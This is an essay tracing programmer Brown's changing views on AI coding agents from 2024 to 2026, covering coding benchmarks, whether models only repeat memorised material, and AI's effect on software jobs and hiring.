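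Brown's most important objection was that the models got help the freelancers hadn't had. A freelancer may have had to ask the client questions or work out what was causing the problem, and the benchmark put whatever that person had learned into the prompt. The models also didn't have to write a proposal or win the job. So a headline about AI "earning" $400,000 on Upwork described only the coding part of the work. The objection shows that the benchmark didn't test whether a model could find out what a client wants, but not that a model would fail to do so. Nothing prevents an AI system from asking questions. The write-up Brown linked said that the benchmark covered management as well as coding, so his description of it as "just the code part" is a little too narrow.

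Brown also couldn't find any test of whether a model's fix had broken something else in the program, and called this a "big miss". If there was none, the omission is serious, because tests written for a particular job detect new damage only in the code they happen to cover. A developer whose fixes keep breaking other features soon becomes a burden to the team.

Finally, he expected models to memorise Expensify's published code before long, as he thought they would with most benchmarks. Something similar happened to SWE-bench Verified, a better-known test in which models try to fix real problems in published software. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value. One reason was that models had seen some of the problems in training, as Brown had warned. The other was that many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected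 correct solutions, which would have made models look worse than they were.

Newer tests come closer to what Brown was asking for. In October 2026, Cognition, the maker of Devin, launched *FrontierCode 2.0*, which grades a change on whether the project's maintainer would merge it. A maintainer can turn down code that works but duplicates an existing function or will be hard to change later, so the grade reflects some of the judgement that ordinary tests leave out. In Anthropic's comparison the following month, its own Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score, 49.1%. A model that writes an acceptable change about half the time is very useful to a developer, but the developer still has to check each change.

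The research group Epoch AI went further and tested six models on tasks from its own staff's work. It reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) that no model met the standard it expects of employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% of that standard and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. Epoch's staff do research rather than commercial software development, so this is only indirect evidence about programmers, but it supports Brown's complaint that benchmark scores are a poor guide to how well a model does a job. On the other hand, two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre, and Fable's average suggests that models have improved a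 great deal since the Devin of 2024.

### Do models only repeat what they have memorised?

Many of these objections rest on a belief about how LLMs work. In April 2025, Brown wrote that AI is good at repeating things it has "already memorized", but bad at judgement and at things it hasn't seen many examples of. His evidence included the study of bugs that models had copied from human programmers, and ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of visual puzzles released in March 2025. Pure LLMs scored 0% on the benchmark and the reasoning systems then available to the public scored below 10%, though at least two people had solved each puzzle within two attempts. Brown liked the test because the web has few worked answers to such puzzles, so a model couldn't recall them.

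Neither result showed a permanent limit. The copied bugs prove that models sometimes repeat their training data, but not that this is all they do, and the ARC-AGI-2 scores described only the models available in one month.

By late 2026 it was wrong to claim in general that AI is limited to things it has seen many examples of. That October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which had been open since 2002. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximate methods is as hard as some of the hardest problems in computer science. The proof came with a version that a computer can check step by step. No model could have memorised a proof, because nobody had found one before. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years,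 said the proof contains a completely new construction.

The part about judgement is harder to refute with a proof. In the same April issue, Brown quoted an expert on a method in which a model produces many candidate answers and then searches for the best. The expert said this doesn't work if nobody can write code that defines a good answer. Mathematics suits the method unusually well, since the conjecture specifies exactly what to prove and a program can check the result. Much of programming suits it too, wherever a team has good tests. But in Brown's example of the overloaded website, no program can determine whether the company should buy the bigger database until the company has decided how slow its pages can be for free users.

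## How has Brown's view changed as the tools improved?

Since 2024, Brown has maintained that a person has to make decisions of that kind. He has changed his mind about how much of the other work AI can take over and how this will affect people's careers. In March 2024 he told experienced engineers that a coding AI could never replace them. By April 2025 he expected AI to disrupt the job market "drastically".

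### From "NEVER" to o1

Brown used the word "NEVER" in the title of his 16 March 2024 video about mid-level and senior jobs and coding AIs like Devin. In the video's description on Internet of Bugs, he argued that if a code generator could do an engineer's main job, the industry would not have needed decades of "Agile/ProjectManagement overhead". Agile is a family of methods for running software teams in short cycles, with frequent meetings to decide what to build next.

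Companies paid for those meetings, which is decent evidence that they found something other than coding difficult. But much of the overhead exists to coordinate a large team. If one developer with a few agents can do the work of eight people, some of the meetings disappear along with the coding.

Brown had limited the claim to the LLMs of the present and near future, and he made no promise to junior programmers.

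Brown's view changed most clearly in autumn 2024, after OpenAI released a preview of its reasoning model o1 on 12 September. He was well placed to notice the difference. Six days before the release, he had posted a comparison of four AIs building a web server, with an unedited recording, because, he said on Internet of Bugs, he was tired of companies' demo videos "glossing over errors". After a short preliminary test of o1, he posted a video titled "ChatGPT-O1 Changes Programming as a Profession. I really hated saying that." Its position in the channel's video list shows that he posted it before early November.

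The title is a real concession, and Brown's reluctance makes it more credible, since his largest audience had come to watch him debunk an AI product. But a sceptic's change of mind also attracts viewers, and the video became the channel's fourth most watched, with about 170,000 views. The title doesn't show whether Brown had given up the claim he made in March. A profession can change a great deal while its senior members keep their jobs, and his next videos suggest that he still thought AI couldn't do some of the work. They included "How Programmer Jobs get created and destroyed, & how AI might change that" and, posted by mid-January 2025, "Programming Skills that AIs Cannot Have & How You Learn Them".

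"Cannot" is nearly as strong as "never", and it rests on a view of LLMs that Brown still held after o1. On 16 January 2025, he wrote on Internet of Bugs that current AIs can't cheat or scheme, because they "just output what they calculate we expect to hear". He also called coding AIs "the Memento Guy", after the film *Memento*, whose hero can't form new memories. The comparison fits a chatbot that starts each session with no memory of yesterday's work. Toolmakers can partly fix this, and many agents now keep notes on a project and read them at the start of the next session, though notes can mislead, as the hero's do in the film.

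### What Brown conceded in 2025

By February 2025, Brown thought LLMs could "replace some lower level code writing now" but still failed at "higher level judgement calls" (newsletter, 24 February). This concession matters much more to beginners than to senior engineers, because employers have traditionally given beginners the lower-level code.

In March, Brown said he was happy to use vibe coding for spikes but opposed it for any code that had to run more than once. He also noticed that people had begun to call any use of an LLM for programming "vibe coding". That would make his rule meaningless, because it would also cover developers who read and test everything the model writes, which isn't what he warned against.

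The rule looked much less secure by the summer of 2026. On 26 August, Willison (2026) quoted the programmer Paul Dix on a project in which AI wrote a million lines of code and then spent a couple of months refining them. Dix said the result was reliable and running on millions of developers' machines. He anticipated the objection that the AI was translating an existing program into another language and could use the original as an "oracle", a source of correct answers to check against. He thought this objection understated the achievement.

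The case refutes Brown's rule if the rule is that nobody should run AI-written code twice, but it is weaker evidence against his reason for the rule. Dix's own conditions were a verification system and "proper direction", so somebody had arranged to check whether the program worked, even if nobody read all million lines. Most new software has no older version to check against, so the developers have to work out the correct answers themselves.

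Brown was also willing to correct himself. In a video about DeepSeek, he spent 48 seconds on how the company's model worked inside, and that segment drew nearly all the complaints. "Mea Culpa. That was dumb of me", Brown wrote on 17 February. He promised to repost the video without the segment, and in future to research a model's internals properly or leave them out. He had started writing a replacement but wasn't yet confident that he knew what he was talking about. A viewer had also pointed him to an article on whether GPT-4 was a "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the network for each piece of text. He hadn't known about this.

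Few commentators with a large audience would have been so frank. The episode also helps show what Brown is an authority on. He has spent decades building and repairing software, and his account of that work deserves a lot of weight, but his claims about what LLMs can never learn depend on how the models work, which he knows less well.

Three weeks later he praised a paper called *Evaluating Intelligence via Trial and Error*. The paper projected that with current techniques, human-level general AI was 70 years away, or would need chips worth 40 million times as much as Apple. The network would have to be 100,000 times larger than the number of neurons in all human brains combined. Brown admitted that the study "does validate my existing biases", but thought it had a mathematical rigour that predictions of imminent general AI lacked. The following week he cited a survey by the Association for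 the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce general AI.

Brown was right to suspect his own enthusiasm. Both findings are about what happens if researchers keep enlarging the same kind of system, and they are little help in predicting how soon someone will find a better method. Brown had just seen one such method, since OpenAI made o1 by training a model to reason, and o1 led him to say the profession had changed. In May 2025 he was still wondering on Internet of Bugs whether GPT-5 would come out "at all", and it came out three months later.

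### From late 2025 to early 2026

In "Generative AI's Place in the History of Tech: A Contrarian View", posted on Internet of Bugs on 2 November 2025, Brown wrote that ChatGPT was not like the transistor, electricity or the Industrial Revolution, and was "not even that important, from a historical standpoint". He was answering people including Sam Altman, who had made the comparison with the transistor.

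Brown's references included Ted Chiang's essay "ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web". A JPEG saves space by throwing away detail, and a computer fills the gaps with a plausible approximation when it displays the picture. Chiang thought an LLM does something similar with its training text. Brown also linked to an article on compression artefacts in medical images, where such an approximation could mislead a doctor. The analogy fits his older view that models mostly repeat what they have memorised, and it has the same weakness, because a blurry copy of the web wouldn't contain a proof that nobody had yet written.

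He also cited two articles about telephone operators, which point to a problem with the historical argument. Automatic switching was far less important than electricity, but it eliminated most operators' jobs. Programmers could therefore accept Brown's ranking of ChatGPT and still have good reason to worry.

Brown's latest known statement on the subject is his February 2026 freeCodeCamp interview, which predates the strongest agents of that year. He and the interviewer, Quincy Larson, discussed the gap between the hype about coding agents and their usefulness. A recent example of hype was Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Andrej Karpathy, the AI researcher who coined the term "vibe coding", had promoted it on 30 January. A security breach exposed his private information the next day, and by 2 February *Fortune* had quoted him calling the site "a dumpster fire".

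The links from the conversation include Anthropic's account of how well Claude 4.6 found security flaws with fuzzing, and a post on the same subject by the security expert Bruce Schneier. Brown was now discussing evidence that an LLM could find serious flaws in other people's programs, when a year earlier he had not heard of one that debugged real code very well. His view of the tools' usefulness had changed more than his verdict on ChatGPT's historical importance might suggest.

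The interview's title calls integration testing "the ultimate dev skill". "Falsehoods Programmers Believe About Names", another of the links, helps explain why a person might still be needed for it. It is a well-known list of assumptions that break software, such as the idea that everyone has exactly one full name. Two parts of a system can each work perfectly but define a name differently. An AI can test for this once somebody thinks of it, and since the list is public, a good model may well suggest the test before a person does. The peculiarities of one company's customers are harder to test for because nobody has published them.

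### Over-hiring or AI?

In February 2025, a graph of falling vacancies for software developers went viral, and Brown responded that the fall was "not a reason to panic". He argued that businesses had moved online in a hurry during the pandemic and hired too many developers, then needed fewer as life went back to normal. He was sure that AI accounted for some of the fall, but thought the end of the boom accounted for more.

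Brown noted that the graph counted postings on a single job board and went back only to 2020, and he wondered whether automated job applications had changed how companies advertise. To get a longer view, he compared it with total employment in the US information sector. The rise to 2022 and the fall to 2024 looked to him like the rise and fall around 2000, when the dot-com bubble burst. He wrote that "we lived through that, and we'll live through this".

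The comparison is less comforting than Brown made it sound. He said the earlier decline lasted from 2000 to 2011, which is a long wait for a new graduate, and the accounts of people who got through it leave out those who left the industry for good. The information sector is also a poor stand-in for programmers, as Brown partly acknowledged. It includes newspapers, film studios and telephone companies, and leaves out the many programmers who work for banks and retailers.

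In emptysqua.re's *Junior engineers tragedy of the commons*, an engineer at the database company MongoDB gives a similar account of the boom and an explanation of the later layoffs that doesn't require AI. When interest rates were near zero, companies like Amazon and Google hired more engineers than they needed, partly to keep them from competitors. Then rates rose and mass layoffs followed. The engineer adds that Elon Musk's cuts at Twitter had shown other employers that a company could fire people almost at random without its site going down.

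Later evidence is less favourable to Brown. In November 2026, according to Axios' *1m+ missing jobs*, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US reported that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The two organisations attributed the gap mainly to reduced hiring rather than layoffs, and named AI as a possible cause.

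The timing partly supports Brown, because the decline began before coding agents were of much use. But a correction for over-hiring should have returned employment to its old trend, and it has fallen well below that. Over-hiring alone no longer looks like a sufficient explanation, though employers may have overcorrected, as they seem to have done after 2000, or higher interest rates may still be holding back hiring. The figures cover all white-collar work, so they don't show how much of the shortfall is among programmers.

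Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI, argued in June 2026 that the evidence was already strong enough to reject the idea that AI will cause mass layoffs once it becomes capable enough. Part of their evidence came from New York, according to Willison (2026) in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*. Employers there must notify the state of large layoffs, and since March 2025 the form has had a box to tick if AI was a cause. None of the more than 160 companies that filed notices in the first full year ticked it.

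That is weak evidence, because a company has little to gain from announcing that it replaced its staff with software. More importantly, an employer that simply stops recruiting doesn't fill in the form at all, and Burning Glass thinks this is how the jobs went missing. New York's zero is therefore compatible with the 1.5 million missing jobs.

Narayanan and Kapoor's account of the work itself is stronger, and very close to Brown's. They concluded from software engineers' descriptions that the real bottlenecks are deciding what to build, verifying and being accountable for the result, and understanding the code and the business well enough to do both. Willison agreed about understanding, but found that AI also helped him decide what to build and verify the result. If he is right, these bottlenecks will ease as the tools improve. Accountability may be the exception, because a client who loses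 money wants a person or a company to hold responsible, however good the code was.

LSE's *Will AI replace coders* warns against inferring what will happen to people's work from what a model can do, but still predicts that AI will be "massively disruptive" to coders' jobs. Brown has held much the same position since April 2025.

### Boris Cherny's view

Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code and leads its development, thinks the end of software engineering as we know it has already begun. In a 2026 interview summarised in OODA Loop's *Claude Code’s creator on the end of the software engineer*, he said he hadn't written a line of code in more than six months. He considers coding effectively "solved" for the kind of work he does. He thought the title "software engineer" could start to disappear by the end of the year and give way to something like "builder", as designers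 and product managers began to ship their own code.

Cherny sells a coding agent, but he also has more experience working with one than almost anyone. His report about his own work is good evidence that an expert can stop typing code, but his situation is unusually favourable because Claude Code is a recent product and its maker also makes the model. He and colleagues found much smaller gains from AI in older code at the company they studied. The forecast about job titles is hard to get wrong, since the old title would "start" disappearing if a handful of employers advertised for "builders".

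Brown and Cherny disagree less about jobs than their reputations suggest. Cherny thinks AI may create more jobs than it destroys, and a "builder" who decides what to make and directs an agent is doing much of what Brown calls an engineer's primary function. They disagree about who can do that work. If Cherny is right, a designer with a good agent no longer needs an engineer for much of it. Brown would expect the designer to need one as soon as real customers had to use the program. Whether the designer does probably depends on how much harm a failure would cause. A designer can safely ship an internal dashboard alone, but few people would want a bank to run its payments on software built without an engineer.

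### Brown's advice

In the spring of 2024, Brown's advice was fairly cheerful. In his titles, he promised that AI would create five new kinds of engineering job and suggested that developers stop worrying and "Learn to Profit from LLMs". That September or October, he recommended doing side projects with AI's help.

Brown's tone was different on 2 April 2025, when he posted "Strategies to Thrive as AIs get Better". He wrote on Internet of Bugs (2025) that AI would keep improving "at least up to some point" and would disrupt the job market even without human-level general AI. He offered five ways to "try to stay relevant": ride the wave, hide from AI, go deep, go wide or go indie. The same month he began looking for developers who wanted to go indie by building their own subscription software. He wanted people in the United States with about five years' experience who could manage for a few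 months without revenue.

By May he was linking to articles under the heading "AI Job Crisis is here now" on Internet of Bugs, although he thought many other careers had it "MUCH worse" than software. He had also posted a video warning of an "Indie Product-Dev Trap", so he evidently didn't think going independent was an easy solution.

In the freeCodeCamp interview, Brown suggested that developers look at smaller companies instead of big technology firms. He also called consulting a great way to escape ageism, which he thinks everyone in the industry will eventually face, and recommended two books on building a network of contacts. This advice makes sense given his view of the job. Clients hire consultants largely to work out what the clients need, and a developer at a small company is more likely to deal with customers directly than one of several thousand engineers at Amazon.

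Brown first reassured developers that employers would need them, but over two years he shifted to helping them depend less on any one employer. Most of the newer advice works best for people who already have experience, savings and contacts. Students have none of these, and the most useful parts for them are to learn testing and to apply to smaller firms.

Getting the first job may be the hardest part. The MongoDB engineer says that many of the company's graduate hires left after a few years, but that some stayed and are now its most senior experts. Every company wants such experts, but each can save money by letting another company train them. AI that writes the lower-level code makes this more tempting because it makes a beginner's early work worth less to the employer.
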